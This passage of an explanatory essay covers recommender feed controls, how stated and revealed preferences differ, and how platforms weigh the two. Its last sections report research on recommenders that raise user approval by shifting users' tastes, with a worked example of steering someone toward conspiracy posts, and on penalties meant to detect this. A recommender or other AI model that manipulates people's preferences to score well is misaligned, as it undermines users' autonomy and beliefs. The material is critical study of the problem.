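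The automated accounts therefore show what the button can do for someone who uses it persistently on one topic and stops watching that topic. Mozilla's experiment is a better guide to ordinary use. Users' ratings fit Mozilla's results more closely, since people also ranked "Don't recommend channel" first. Users can check whether that button works by seeing whether the channel still appears. In Mozilla's data, the rejected channel's share of recommendations fell from about 0.4% to 0.1%, a large reduction, but people were still shown some videos from channels they had rejected.

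Many of Mozilla's volunteers said that unwanted videos came back. One person removed a video about a grandmother who ate cookie dough for lunch from their history, but over the next three months YouTube kept recommending similar medical horror stories, about people who had drunk glow sticks or eaten silica gel. Another volunteer called the algorithm "incapable of remembering a lesson for very long". However, the controls prevented a similar share of bad recommendations after a month as in the first week, so Mozilla's figures don't support the idea that the feedback wears off. People could get the same impression from a control that lets most unwanted videos through from the start.

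### Controls that do nothing

People can also believe that a control works when it doesn't. Vaccaro and colleagues (2018), in *The Illusion of Control*, gave people a feed with settings that were hard to check, such as a slider for how popular the posts should be. For some people, the slider put the posts in random order. People were more satisfied with their feed when it had controls, "whether they worked or not". When the posts didn't match the setting, people often blamed themselves or found a reason why the posts did fit.

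A later experiment found a much weaker effect. Hsu, Koshy and colleagues (2025), in *Placebo Effect of Control Settings in Feeds Are Not Always Strong*, showed Twitter feeds to 762 people from a representative sample of American adults. Each person had no slider, a working slider or a dummy slider. The dummy raised satisfaction only slightly, and a follow-up with 123 Twitter users found the same small effect.

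Hsu and colleagues designed the experiment to separate four possible causes. People might expect the slider to improve the feed and then see the improvement they expect. They might have learned to find clicking satisfying in itself. They might value having a control even if they never touch it. Or a random order might be more interesting than a chronological one, in which case the dummy slider would actually improve the feed. Satisfaction rose only among people who had moved the slider, which fits the first explanation and counts against the idea that merely having a control pleases people. However, people chose whether to move it, and those who did may have differed from the rest in other ways.

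Even a small placebo effect is a problem for studies that evaluate a control by asking people whether they like it. Letterboxd users who tried written requests, for example, rated their control over recommendations a point higher than with filters alone, but the study didn't include a request box that had no effect on recommendations. Including one would show how much of that increase came from the recommendations.

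People may also wrongly conclude that a control is a dummy, and stop using it, if it works slowly and gives no sign that it is working. Vaccaro and colleagues found that using existing social media controls had little effect on people's satisfaction with their feeds, although the TikTok audit shows that at least one such control can change a feed a great deal.

Hsu and colleagues think that dummy controls on social media are rarely ethical, partly because people rely on their feeds for news and could misjudge how popular a post is. They allow some exceptions. A platform might quietly ignore requests for more dieting videos from someone with an eating disorder, on the grounds that the person would endorse this for their health. But the platform would be guessing what the person would endorse, and it could avoid the deception by telling them that it doesn't promote such videos on request.

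### Asking people while they scroll

If people forget about settings pages, a system could prompt them with questions instead. Some participants in the 2024 workshop hoped that an AI assistant would increase the use of controls, because people could say what they want instead of searching for the right button. Others doubted that people who rarely press a button would write whole sentences.

Barua and colleagues' system, Compass, requires much less from users. It is a browser extension for YouTube Shorts, a feed of short videos. A user names a topic and chooses "See More" or "Avoid". Suppose Maria chooses to see more science facts. If a video about an unusual human custom comes up and Compass can't tell whether it fits, it prompts her to decide without leaving the feed. If she watches several video game clips and then dislikes one, it suggests adding "video games" to her topics to avoid.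 It also occasionally shows her a summary of what she has been watching.

Compass can act on her answers without YouTube's cooperation. It deletes unwanted videos before they reach the screen. When fewer than 6% of the videos from the past 48 hours match a topic she wants, it searches for such videos in a background tab, then plays and likes them so that YouTube will recommend more. If that takes too long, it inserts suitable videos directly into the feed. This gives her quick results, but it also adds likes she never gave to her YouTube record.

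The researchers tested Compass with 15 people over ten days, in up to five half-hour sessions each. Eight used the full system. The other seven used a version without prompts and had to open a separate page to change their preferences or start another round of background searches.

| Average per person | With prompts | Without prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Changes to existing preferences | 11.50 | 0.14 |
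| Share of videos on wanted topics | 49.3% | 20.3% |
| Share of watch time on wanted topics | 58.7% | 21.0% |
| Rounds of background searching and liking | 21.5 | 5.9 |

The seven people without prompts made a single change between them. One forgot that the system existed and described it as "out of sight, out of mind". Those with prompts made 73 of their 92 changes in the feed itself. They also used YouTube's like and dislike buttons more, probably because pressing them could now produce a visible response. The prompts don't seem to have annoyed them, since both groups rated the usability of their version almost equally high.

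The gap in wanted content is weaker evidence that the prompts helped, because the full system also did far more automatically. It inserted 107 videos directly, which the other version couldn't do. Feeds with the full system matched people's wishes well from the start and stayed at about that level. If the benefit had come mainly from refining preferences, it should have grown from session to session. Testing a version with the same automation but no prompts would show how much the prompts contribute. The two groups didn't differ significantly on topics that people wanted to avoid, which both versions filtered out automatically.

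Fifteen people are also too few to support firm conclusions, and Barua and colleagues call their results suggestive. They recruited through personal contacts at a university, aimed mainly at 18- to 24-year-olds, and paid each participant $80. Everyone used a computer, although most people watch short videos on a phone. A new tool can still be interesting after ten days, and people who tolerate a question during five paid sessions may start dismissing it after several months.

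The users with prompts felt more in control of their feed. They also rated their scrolling as more purposeful and their time as better spent, but those differences weren't statistically significant. Almost all their requests were about topics, such as restaurants in New York or AI-generated videos, rather than the pace of the feed or their own compulsive use of it. Barua and colleagues suspect that asking people during the feed caused this by directing their attention to whatever was on the screen.

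## What people say they want compared with what they choose

Suppose Maria has told her feed "old aircraft yes, accidents no", but she still watches a crash video to the end whenever one gets through. Her words and her behaviour give the recommender opposite evidence about whether she wants crash videos. Engineers have usually trusted behaviour, reasoning that people can say anything but spend their time on what they like.

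### Chips and salad

In *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022) question whether people's choices show what they want. They give the example of a party guest who empties a bowl of potato chips. The host could conclude that the guest loves chips and refill the bowl, while the guest is hoping that someone will take it away. If the bowl had held salad, refilling it would probably have been right.

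One model treats a person as two selves. System 1 is impulsive and reacts only to the item on the screen, while System 2 looks ahead and decides whether to open the app.

- While system 2 is interested, each item is worth v̄ to it on average. Each item also costs W, the value of whatever else the person could have done with the time.
- After each item, system 2 stays interested with probability q. Once it has had enough, further items are worth nothing to it but still cost W.
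- Each item appeals to system 1 with probability p, which Kleinberg and his co-authors call "moreishness". When an item does, the person goes on to the next one without considering whether to leave.

System 2 therefore enjoys 1/(1 − q) items on average. It then wants to leave but can't until an item fails to hold system 1, which takes another p/(1 − p) items on average. The expected session length T and net value S are

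T = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

S = (v̄ − W)/(1 − q) − W · p/(1 − p)

If S is negative, system 2 never opens the app. The table shows what happens as the items become more moreish, with v̄ = 2, W = 1 and q = 0.9.

| Moreishness p | Items per session | Net value to the person |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 10 |
| 0.5 | 11 | 9 |
| 0.8 | 14 | 6 |
| 0.9 | 19 | 1 |
| 0.909 | 20 | 0 |
| 0.92 | 0 (stays away) | 0 |

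A platform that measures only session length will keep raising p, because each increase lengthens sessions until the person suddenly quits. Kleinberg and his co-authors prove that when a platform can change only p, the value that maximises engagement leaves the person with a net value of zero. But with p = 0 and q = 0.95, the person also views 20 items on average, enjoys all of them and gets a net value of 20. The platform can't distinguish these cases by observing what people do during a session.

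The same conflict can arise between two feeds. Suppose Maria spends 60 minutes on one and later endorses 15 of them, while she spends 25 minutes on the other and endorses 20. The first feed does better in a test that measures viewing time. The second is better for Maria, even if a regretted minute does her very little harm, because it gives her five more minutes that she is glad of and 40 fewer that she regrets.

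Raising engagement can help the person up to a point, since moreish items can also be better ones. Suppose each item's value rises with its moreishness p, so that v̄ = 2 + p. The person then does best at p = 0.68, with sessions of about 12 items and a net value of 14.7. The platform gets the longest sessions at p = 0.95, where the person goes through about 30 items and gets no net value.

The platform in this model is designed only to make its users happy, so the result doesn't depend on greed. A charity that reordered the feed using the same data would make the same mistake. The model assumes, rather than shows, that system 2's preferences are the person's "actual" ones. In the model, system 2 decides whether to open the app, so retention is better evidence of value than session length, but it is still weak evidence, because at p = 0.9 people keep coming back for a net value of 1.

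### What people said about their own Twitter feeds

*Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2025) tested whether people want what an engagement-based feed picks for them. In February 2023, the researchers recruited 806 Twitter users and used their browsers to collect the first ten tweets the algorithm would have shown each person. They also collected the ten most recent tweets from accounts that person followed. Each participant then saw these tweets in random order and said, among other things, whether they wanted to be shown tweets like each one.

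The table gives the algorithm's effect compared with the chronological feed, in standard deviations (a measure of how widely answers vary).

| Outcome | Effect of the algorithm |
|---|---|
| Anger expressed in tweets | +0.47 |
| Anger expressed in political tweets | +0.75 |
| Hostility towards the other political side | +0.24 |
| Readers' feelings about the other side | −0.17 |
| Wanting to see such tweets, all topics | +0.06 |
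| Wanting to see such tweets, politics only | −0.18 |

Twitter's own tests had found that people spent more time on the platform when the algorithm ranked tweets by engagement than when the feed was chronological. But the algorithm chose political tweets that people wanted less than those in the chronological feed. Across all topics, people slightly preferred the algorithm's choices.

Milli and her co-authors then built a third feed from the same 20 or so tweets per person. They scored each tweet 1 for "yes", 0 for "indifferent" and −1 for "no", kept the top ten and broke ties at random. This feed was less angry, partisan and hostile than the algorithm's. But the improvement came almost entirely from removing tweets by the other side and attacks on the reader's own side. Attacks on the other side were about as common as in the algorithm's feed.

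The researchers avoided this by breaking ties in favor of less hostile tweets. The feed became much less hostile without giving people more tweets from their own side. Ties were common because people had only three possible answers, so the researchers could reduce hostility without overruling anything people had said.

The test's pool contained only about 20 tweets, and the algorithm had chosen half of them, so participants may have had few civil posts from the other side to approve of. The participants were also younger and more likely to be Democrats than Twitter users in a national survey.

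An earlier study of Facebook by Agan and colleagues, which Milli and her co-authors discuss, found the opposite pattern for race and religion. Ranking by engagement showed people more posts from their own group than ranking by stated preference did. People may favour their own race or religion by reflex and disown this when asked, but favour their own party deliberately. If so, the reflective self in the two-selves model isn't always the more open-minded one.

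### Some behaviour is closer to what people say

Engagement includes very different actions. In *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions*, Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026) asked 715 US users of X about 19 basic values, such as caring and tradition, and had a language model label the values expressed in the posts available to their feeds. They then compared each person's ranking of the values with the ranking in the posts, using a correlation where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation.

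On average, people's values correlated positively with the posts of accounts they followed (0.30) but negatively with which of those posts the algorithm promoted (−0.15). The negative correlation was stronger for Democrats (−0.23) than for Republicans (−0.04). In a replication, the correlation for Republicans was slightly positive.

| Action | Match with stated values, Democrats | Match with stated values, Republicans |
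|---|---|---|
| Repost | 0.41 | 0.28 |
| Like | 0.25 | 0.22 |
| Reply | −0.07 | 0.06 |

People often reply to argue. Replies made up only 6.8% of the recorded engagement, but X's ranking formula gives a predicted reply far more weight than a predicted like. Epstein and his co-authors suggest that angry replies lead the algorithm to show people more of what they object to. They haven't tested this explanation directly, and their figures for personal engagement come from just 961 actions by 149 people. If the pattern holds, a platform could bring its feed closer to people's stated values without asking them anything, by changing the weights on behaviour it already records.

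### The case against asking

What people say they want can also be unreliable. Franklin, Ashton and colleagues (2022) note in *Recognising the importance of preference change* that people may not report their preferences honestly. Psychologists have also measured several ways in which honest answers can mislead.

People's stated preferences tend to reflect ideals, intentions and socially desirable responses, according to *Alignment Revisited* (2025), a study of language models that uses a framework from economics. In 1999, Daniel Read, George Loewenstein and Shobana Kalyanaraman had people choose films to watch on several dates. Most chose something lowbrow for the first viewing, but only 37% did so for the second and 29% for the third. Similarly, a user who lists her interests at lunch may sincerely ask a recommender for documentaries that she then skips every evening.

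People sometimes have no settled taste to report. In a test that Ariely, Loewenstein and Prelec described in 2006, the researchers asked some students whether they would pay to attend a poetry reading and others whether they would attend if paid. Both groups then learned that the reading was free. Of those first asked about paying, 35% wanted to go, compared with 8% of those first offered money. Both groups answered the same final question, so its wording doesn't explain the difference. If a recommender prompts Maria for her opinion of an unfamiliar kind of video, she may make up an answer on the spot from whatever cues are on the screen.

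Asking people for their reasons is even riskier. In 1977, Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson reported asking passers-by to pick the best of four pairs of nylon stockings, which were identical. The pair on the far right got 40% of the choices and the one on the far left got 12%. Nobody gave position as a reason, and almost everyone denied that it could have mattered. Maria might likewise blame a video's topic when its thumbnail put her off, and the recommender would then wrongly remove videos on that topic.

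People with stable opinions don't seem to be any better at saying what drives their choices. *Moral Change or Noise?* (2025) compared people's rankings of the features that mattered most to their moral judgements with rankings from a model of their actual answers. The gap between the two rankings didn't differ significantly between people whose judgements stayed stable over time and those whose judgements changed.

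People also leave things out when they say what they want. In a 2008 study, Samuel Bond, Kurt Carlson and Ralph Keeney asked people to list their objectives for a decision, then showed them a longer list. People had omitted nearly half of the objectives they then recognised as their own, and they considered the missing ones almost as important as those they had named. A recommender therefore shouldn't treat an interest missing from a user's profile as something the user dislikes.

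Finally, people's answers change with their state and over time. In 1998, Read and Barbara van Leeuwen had office workers choose a snack to receive a week later, at an hour when they would probably be hungry. Of those who were hungry when they chose, 78% picked something unhealthy, compared with 56% of those who weren't. In 2009, Xavier Amatriain, Josep Pujol and Nuria Oliver asked people to rate the same films more than once, and a person's two ratings of a film typically differed by between 0.56 and 0.82 stars.

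Several of these experiments also give reasons to doubt behaviour as a guide to what people want. The passers-by explained their choice of stockings badly, but the choice itself also had nothing to do with the stockings, much as people click on whatever is at the top of a list. The film experiment shows that people choose differently for today and for later, but it doesn't show which choice they would be happier with.

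### A news feed for someone else

Two studies from 2026 compared the news people say they want with the news they engage with. The first, *Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation* (Kim, Buntain and Ciampaglia, 2026), studied Americans aged 18 to 24. Participants had one minute to scroll through eight Facebook posts and react as they normally would. They then divided ten coins among eight similar posts to show how much of each kind they wanted in an ideal feed. They gave significantly more coins to posts from high-quality sources, but while scrolling they had engaged with such posts no more than with the rest.

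We can't tell from this study how common such a gap is, because Kim and colleagues kept only people who had one. Participants had to react to low-quality news and then give that category at most one coin. The researchers turned away four people who didn't, which left a sample of 20. One coin is also a weak rejection if it went to a single post, since an even split would give each post 1.25 coins.

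In interviews, participants built a news feed from 15 posts for one of three invented people: a liberal activist, an undecided 18-year-old or a young conservative. Kim and colleagues compared these feeds with a ranking of the same posts by total engagement on Facebook. The participants' feeds resembled that ranking less than randomly ordered feeds did, and they put more trustworthy sources at the top. They also mixed political views about as much as the engagement ranking did, which the researchers take as a sign that following stated preferences needn't create echo chambers.

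Kim's study and the Twitter study gave participants different tasks, which may explain why their results seem to conflict. Milli's participants judged tweets for their own feeds, while Kim's chose for a stranger so that they would worry less about looking good. But choosing for someone else also removes the temptation to pick what is fun or flatters one's own side. The engagement ranking reflected the reactions of Facebook users in general, so neither feed was evidence of what the 20 participants wanted to read.

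### Stated interests in a news app

*When Exposure Is Not Attention* (Park, 2026), the other study, draws on far more behavioural data. Park analysed six months of records from a mobile news app whose users select their interests when they join, and compared the categories 698 users selected with the three they clicked on most. For 77% of these users, the most-clicked category was among their selected interests.

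A large share of this agreement would occur by chance, because many people choose popular categories and many people read them. When Park paired each user with someone else's stated interests, the figure was still 62%. It was 55% with random categories drawn in proportion to their popularity.

Park also measured how far the whole sets overlapped, using the Jaccard index:

overlap = categories in both sets / categories in either set

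If Maria names politics, science and travel but mostly reads politics, crime and sport, one of the five categories is in both sets, so the overlap is 0.2. The average overlap among the 698 users was 0.23, compared with 0.16 and 0.14 in the two chance comparisons. Stated interests therefore help predict what people will read, but don't reveal much about their second and third choices.

The low score exaggerates the disagreement, though. Someone who names ten categories, including all three of the ones they read most, scores only 0.3. Many users also clicked too few articles for their three favourite categories to mean much. Only 302 of the 698 had at least five clicks, and their average overlap was 0.30.

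The clicks, too, reflect more than people's tastes. About 65% came from parts of the app that present headlines, where editors and the day's events influence what people see. Clicks matched stated interests better when people opened articles from a category page, which they had to select themselves. Park can't tell whether people read the articles they opened. Some users may also have edited their profiles to fit what they had been reading, and the app kept only the latest version of each profile.

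Park concludes that people's reading is broader and more dependent on the situation than their lists, and that the profiles haven't failed. This is plausible, but the figures would also fit people who exaggerate their interest in science.

### Why a mismatch doesn't identify the culprit

Maria's clicks on crash videos may mean that she secretly enjoys them, or that she can't resist them and wishes she could. She may also have wanted them only during the week before her flight. When two signals conflict, either or both could be wrong, or each could be right about a different moment.

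Some simple algebra makes the problem clearer. Suppose clicks and answers are each imperfect measures of what a person wants, and their errors are unrelated. Then

corr(clicks, answers) = corr(clicks, wants) × corr(answers, wants)

If clicks and answers have a correlation of 0.3, the clicks may be a nearly perfect measure of what people want (a correlation of 0.95) and the answers a poor one (0.32), or the other way round. Collecting more data on the same two signals can't show which is true.

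A third measure could show whether clicks or answers are closer to what people want. Suppose the platform asks people a month later whether they are glad they saw each item, and their verdicts have a correlation of 0.2 with clicks and 0.4 with the earlier answers (all figures here are invented). Each pair of measures gives one equation like the one above, and solving the three together gives a correlation with what people want of 0.39 for clicks and 0.77 for answers. This result would favour answers, but the later verdicts are also answers, so the same bias can affect both. If Maria likes to think of herself as someone who avoids crash videos, her vanity affects what she says both times. The errors in the two measures are then related, and the calculation overstates the correlation between answers and what people want.

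Franklin and colleagues cite a more general result from 2018, in which Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann showed that a person's behaviour can't reveal both what they prefer and how rational they are unless the observer makes normative assumptions. A person who watches a crash video to the end could be rational and like it, or irrational and not like it. Someone has to decide which kinds of behaviour count as mistakes, because clicks alone don't show this.

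### Which evidence should decide

Behaviour is the most reliable guide to what people want when they choose deliberately, have to give something up and already know what they will get, as when someone buys the same coffee every month. It is least reliable when the next video starts by itself. Franklin and colleagues report that the industry has largely dropped systems that use people's ratings because they predicted behaviour less well. But judging systems by how well they predict behaviour favours those that learn from behaviour.

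Relying on statements alone would also serve Maria badly. Her evening feed would contain the documentaries she asked for at lunch but none of the interests she forgot to mention, and she might stop opening it. Statements seem better suited to setting limits than to choosing every item. Maria can say "no accidents" once she recognises one thing she doesn't want, but describing a good evening's viewing in full would take more insight into her own tastes than most people have into theirs.

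Milli and her co-authors want platforms to give more weight to what users say they want while still using engagement data. This is sensible, but it leaves open how much weight to give statements, which determines what the system recommends when the two signals conflict. It would help to use the signals for different decisions. The system could use Maria's statements to set topics and limits, and her behaviour to rank items within them, for instance by placing restorations above air shows if her viewing suggests she prefers them. It could also add a few items from outside her list to find interests she left out, and ask her about them afterwards. A platform could survey users about a small sample of sessions to learn which kinds of content they watch a lot but don't value, then rely less on viewing time for those kinds.

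The most ambitious position is that a recommender should aim at reflective preferences. *Recommended Selves* (2026) defends a version of this, using an example from the philosophers Schuster and Lazar of a person who clicks on headlines such as "she was famous in the 90s" but would rather not be the kind of person who does. The paper argues that behavioural data can't reveal that wish, so a recommender has to ask people what they want from their recommendations, and should also explain why it shows them what it does. The claim about behavioural data is too strong if behaviour includes setting a screen-time limit or deleting an app, which people often do because they have such a wish. But those actions are rare and provide little information about which posts to show instead.

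Theories of idealised preference usually focus on what a person would want with full information, no pressure and enough time to think. Franklin and colleagues object that these conditions are themselves preferences about preferences, and that some people feel their true wishes emerge in the emotional parts of life. They add that a weak wish to be different shouldn't automatically override a strong desire. Thinking harder can also lead to worse choices. Wilson and colleagues found in 1993 that students who had to analyse their reasons before choosing a poster were less happy with it weeks later than students who simply chose.

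This suggests asking people to judge what they have already seen instead of asking them to predict what they will want. Maria could look back at two weeks, one with crash videos and one without, and choose the one she preferred. If she gives the same answer on a calm Sunday and on a Thursday when she is tired, the platform has good reason to follow it. If her answers differ, the platform has learned that she wants different things on different days, and neither answer has to be a mistake.

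### The charge of paternalism

One objection is that a platform that ignores Maria's clicks for her own good treats an adult like a child. On this view, if she watches crash videos, the company has no business deciding that her calmer self is the real one. The two-selves model invites this objection because it assumes that the calmer self is the real one.

Part of the reply is that a feed can't be neutral between the two selves. A feed that learns from viewing time favors the impulsive one, and nobody asked Maria about that either. But this reply doesn't justify every correction, because it matters who decides. If Maria sets a limit, the platform is following her instructions when it enforces that limit, even if she is tempted to break it. If the company concludes from her data that she would be better off with fewer crash videos and quietly removes them, the objection still applies.

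A limit that a user sets for herself will do little to help her at midnight if she can lift it with one tap, but if she can never lift it, she is permanently bound by a decision she made when she was calmer. A reasonable compromise is to let her cancel the limit whenever she likes, with the change taking effect the next morning.

### What individual preferences leave out

Suppose Maria, after long reflection, wants a feed full of posts that mock the other party. Under every position discussed so far, she would eventually get it. The Twitter experiment suggests that such wishes are common, since ranking posts by users' stated preferences left attacks on the other side about as frequent as before.

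What a feed shows one person can also affect others. For *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization* (Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues, 2025), researchers reordered the feeds of 1,256 X users for ten days during the 2024 presidential campaign. Increasing or reducing the amount of hostile and antidemocratic content users saw shifted their feelings about the other party by more than 2 points on a 100-point scale. This change is small for one person, but a platform's ranking affects millions of people who vote and live alongside each other.

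Boutilier and colleagues imagine a recommender that knows everyone's tastes perfectly and gives each user the best match. They argue that even this recommender wouldn't be benevolent, because it would maximise total satisfaction without regard to how fairly it was shared, and would ignore the costs and interests of the people who make the content. If those people stopped making content, users would eventually lose out too.

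Taking others into account may reduce engagement on a platform somewhat. The Decoder reported that in a reranking experiment on X, people with cleaner feeds spent less time there and gave fewer likes. However, Milli and her co-authors cite work by Piccardi's team in which moving hostile posts down didn't reduce liking and sharing. Users may also lose little. Northwestern University (2026) describes an eight-week trial of a feed that gave less room to extreme and very frequent posters. The feed reduced people's exposure to toxic content, and they continued to enjoy the platform.

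To protect other people, a platform can add a separate term to its ranking formula for a post's effects on them, or use those effects to break ties, as Milli and her co-authors did. Either way, it should present the rule as its own judgement about public harm. It shouldn't claim that Maria asked for less mockery, because her answers show that she didn't.

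## When the system shapes the feedback it learns from

What the recommender shows Maria can also change her answers by changing her tastes, which is called a preference shift. A system that learns from her approval can score well either by giving her what she wants or by changing her tastes to favor what it can supply more easily. Asking her directly doesn't rule out the second option, because her honest answers would reflect her changed tastes.

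Suppose a platform asks Maria for her opinion over 20 rounds and can follow one of two policies, or rules for choosing what to show. Policy A shows her restored aircraft, and her approval is 0.6 in every round, 12 in total. Policy B shows her posts claiming that airlines cover up accidents. She dislikes most of them at first, so her approval is 0.4 for five rounds. By then she has begun to believe them, and it is 0.9 for the other 15:

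5 × 0.4 + 15 × 0.9 = 15.5

A system that maximises total approval picks B. It can learn to do so without any concept of belief or aim to deceive her, as long as this sequence of posts gets a higher total in training. Better surveys wouldn't help, because 0.9 accurately measures how she feels by then.

The choice depends on the system's horizon, the number of rounds of approval it adds up. After eight rounds, A leads by 4.8 to 4.7, but after nine, B leads by 5.6 to 5.4. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) proves a general version of this result for a simplified setting where a person can switch once, irreversibly, from one set of tastes to another. If the average approval after the switch is higher than the best the system could get without it, a long enough horizon always makes the switch worthwhile for the system.

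A ranking formula that predicts approval for one item at a time would start with A. But a short horizon isn't a reliable defence, because a short-sighted system ignores later harm. Clickbait, for example, gets clicks immediately but erodes trust over time. A company can also lengthen the horizon without noticing. If it tests A and B for 20 weeks and keeps the version with more approval, it will choose B, even though neither version plans ahead.

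There is little evidence of how often real recommenders benefit from changing people's tastes. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) examines a live video recommender trained with reinforcement learning, in which one change to the training raised watch time by 0.85%. The experiment didn't isolate any effect of recommendations on people's later tastes, so the gain could have come entirely from better lists of recommendations.

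### Ratings that follow the prediction

A recommender system can influence the ratings people give much faster than it can change their tastes. In 2003, Dan Cosley and colleagues had MovieLens users rate films while the site displayed its predictions, some of which the researchers had raised or lowered. People tended to rate towards the displayed number whether or not it was accurate. In *Do Recommender Systems Manipulate Consumer Preferences?* (2013), Gediminas Adomavicius and colleagues reported laboratory experiments in which people rated television programmes straight after watching them. The rating the system displayed beforehand acted as an anchor, pulling their own ratings up or down.

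Suppose Maria would give a film three stars, but the site shows her a prediction of five, and seeing it moves her rating a quarter of the way toward five, to 3.5. The prediction now seems off by 1.5 stars instead of two, and the system trains on a rating that it partly produced. If it had predicted one star, she would have given the film 2.5.

Designers can easily avoid this particular bias by asking for the rating before showing the prediction. A dashboard could likewise ask Maria to name her interests before showing its own list, since a line such as "you enjoy air disasters" may also anchor her answer.

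But no way of asking people what they prefer is completely neutral, since they often form a preference while answering. Kanwal and Tran (2026) point out in *Constructive Alignment* that choosing an option can also make people value it more, mostly when their initial preference was weak. If Maria picks a biplane post over a glider post almost at random, she may come to prefer biplanes.

### Predicting a shift before it happens

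Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, propose estimating how a new recommender would change people's tastes before anyone uses it. Their method starts from an assumption about how people choose from a list:

P(x) ∝ share(x) · exp(β · uᵀx)

Here u is a vector of the person's current tastes, x is an item, share(x) is how common that kind of item is in the list, and β is how consistently the person picks what suits them best. The method then works in three steps:

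1. A neural network takes a person's past lists and choices and estimates u. Nobody can observe u, so training adjusts the network until its estimates, put into the formula, predict the person's next choice.
2. The new recommender picks a list for a simulated person, and the network and the formula together produce a choice. The program adds both to the history and repeats the process.
3. After many such runs, the researchers average the results to see where people's tastes would probably move.

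To penalise unwanted shifts, they score each chosen item three times:

value = uᵀx + ν₁ · u_startᵀx + ν₂ · u_randomᵀx

The first term uses the person's current tastes, the second the tastes they started with, and the third the tastes they would have developed if the system had shown them random items. The researchers treat the last two as "safe" baselines. An item scores well only if it would also have appealed to the person without the recommender's influence.

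They tested this on simulated users whose tastes gradually shifted towards those they expected the feed to satisfy. Users with certain tastes also chose more consistently, which gave the recommender an incentive to push everyone towards those tastes. The table gives total scores for the case where the researchers had full access to how the simulated users worked.

| Recommender | Current tastes | Starting tastes | Random-feed tastes | Sum |
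|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short-sighted, no penalty | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 | 9.69 |
| Long-horizon, no penalty | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 | 6.33 |
| Short-sighted, with penalty | 6.20 | 3.61 | 3.10 | 12.90 |
| Long-horizon, with penalty | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 | 16.05 |

The long-horizon system without a penalty behaved like policy B. It scored best on people's current tastes by showing them items that they wouldn't have wanted earlier. The penalty largely prevented this, but it also lowered the score on current tastes by 30%, to below that of the short-sighted system without a penalty. The paper calls this loss slight, but a company that depends on engagement would probably disagree.

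In practice, a platform would have to rely on the network's estimates. When the researchers trained the recommenders on users simulated by the network, its estimate of the unpenalised system's sum was 7.17, when the true value was 3.36. The network's estimates still ranked the penalised system higher. So they could help a platform choose between two recommenders, but they could also make a harmful one look fairly harmless. The researchers designed the simulation so that recommenders would benefit from manipulating users, and they note that this may not be true in real settings.

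### Which tastes should count

With the penalty included, policy A scores higher than policy B in Maria's case if both weights are 1 and a random feed would have left her tastes unchanged. Policy A scores 12 on each of the three terms, for a total of 36. Policy B scores 15.5 on her current tastes but only 8 on each of the other two terms, because with her original tastes she would have given every post 0.4. Its total is 31.5.

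The result changes if the platform is full of cover-up stories. Suppose a random feed would also have convinced her, but only after ten rounds, and that once convinced she rates posts about restored aircraft 0.3. A now scores 9 and B scores 13 on the tastes she would have had with a random feed. The totals become 33 for A and 36.5 for B, so the penalised system picks B.

A random feed is therefore a questionable standard for how tastes develop naturally. The researchers' ideal was a person who could see and absorb all the available content and decide freely how to develop, but nobody can collect data from such a person, so they used random lists. People's tastes at the start of a test have a different weakness as a standard, because most people have used recommenders for years and their tastes already reflect earlier systems.

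Carroll and colleagues (2024) compare eight possible objectives for a system that can influence people's tastes, and find that each either permits undesirable influence or is too cautious. The table applies five of these objectives to Maria's case, assuming that she would rate a chronological feed 0.5 whatever her tastes.

| What the system maximises | Policy A | Policy B | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
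| Approval by her tastes at the time | 12 | 15.5 | B |
| Approval of all 20 rounds by her tastes at the end | 12 | 18 | B |
| Approval of all 20 rounds by her tastes at the start | 12 | 8 | A |
| Approval in the next round only | 0.6 | 0.4 | A |
| Must be at least as good as the chronological feed (10) by both sets of tastes | 12 and 6 | 8 and 18 | Neither |

Judging by Maria's tastes at the end favours B most strongly, which is a problem for asking people afterwards which week they preferred. Hindsight helps when Maria has learned what she enjoys, but not when the posts have changed her standards.

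Judging by Maria's initial tastes gives the right answer in this case, but it can hold people to preferences they no longer have. If she had arrived already believing in cover-ups, the system would keep recommending material that supports that belief even after she began to doubt it. This approach can also make people miserable. In an example the researchers adapt from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man longs to be a poet but would hate being one. A system that judged by his original ambition would keep him writing.

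The last rule in the table allows a policy only if no version of Maria would be worse off than without the recommender. Neither policy passes, so she gets the chronological feed. This rule is safe, but it blocks almost any change that one version of her would dislike, including some she might be grateful for.

Suppose policy B offers a course in aerodynamics instead of conspiracy theories. The first five lessons are hard work, and after that she loves them and finds her old biplane posts a little dull. The numbers are all the same as before, but B now seems the better choice. A formula that uses only these numbers can't rank A higher in one case and B higher in the other.

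### Preferences about preferences

Someone therefore has to supply the missing information, and Ashton and Franklin (2022) argue in *Solutions to preference manipulation in recommender systems require knowledge of meta-preferences* that it should be the user. A meta-preference is a preference about one's own preferences, such as a wish to stop or start liking something. One of the authors, for example, dislikes mushrooms but would like to enjoy them because he feels he is missing out.

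Ashton and Franklin use this point to criticize the 2022 penalty. If the mushroom hater's recommender leads him to enjoy mushrooms, he is pleased, but the penalty would count the change as harm because it shifts his tastes away from every baseline. They add that a system that doesn't help people change in ways they want could leave them with tastes they would rather lose.

People also care how a change comes about. Franklin and colleagues discuss the view that subliminal influence is wrong because it gives people preferences whose origin they can't understand. Maria might accept becoming suspicious of airlines after reading an accident investigation, but not after seeing 300 posts that a system chose because they kept her approving.

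Ashton and Franklin propose asking for consent beforehand, much as film classifications warn viewers about content. The platform could tell Maria, "People who follow these posts often become much more distrustful of airlines. Do you want to see them?" She would probably decline. If it told her that people who finish the aerodynamics course often lose interest in simpler posts, she might accept. Of the remedies considered here, only this one can lead to A in the first story and B in the second.

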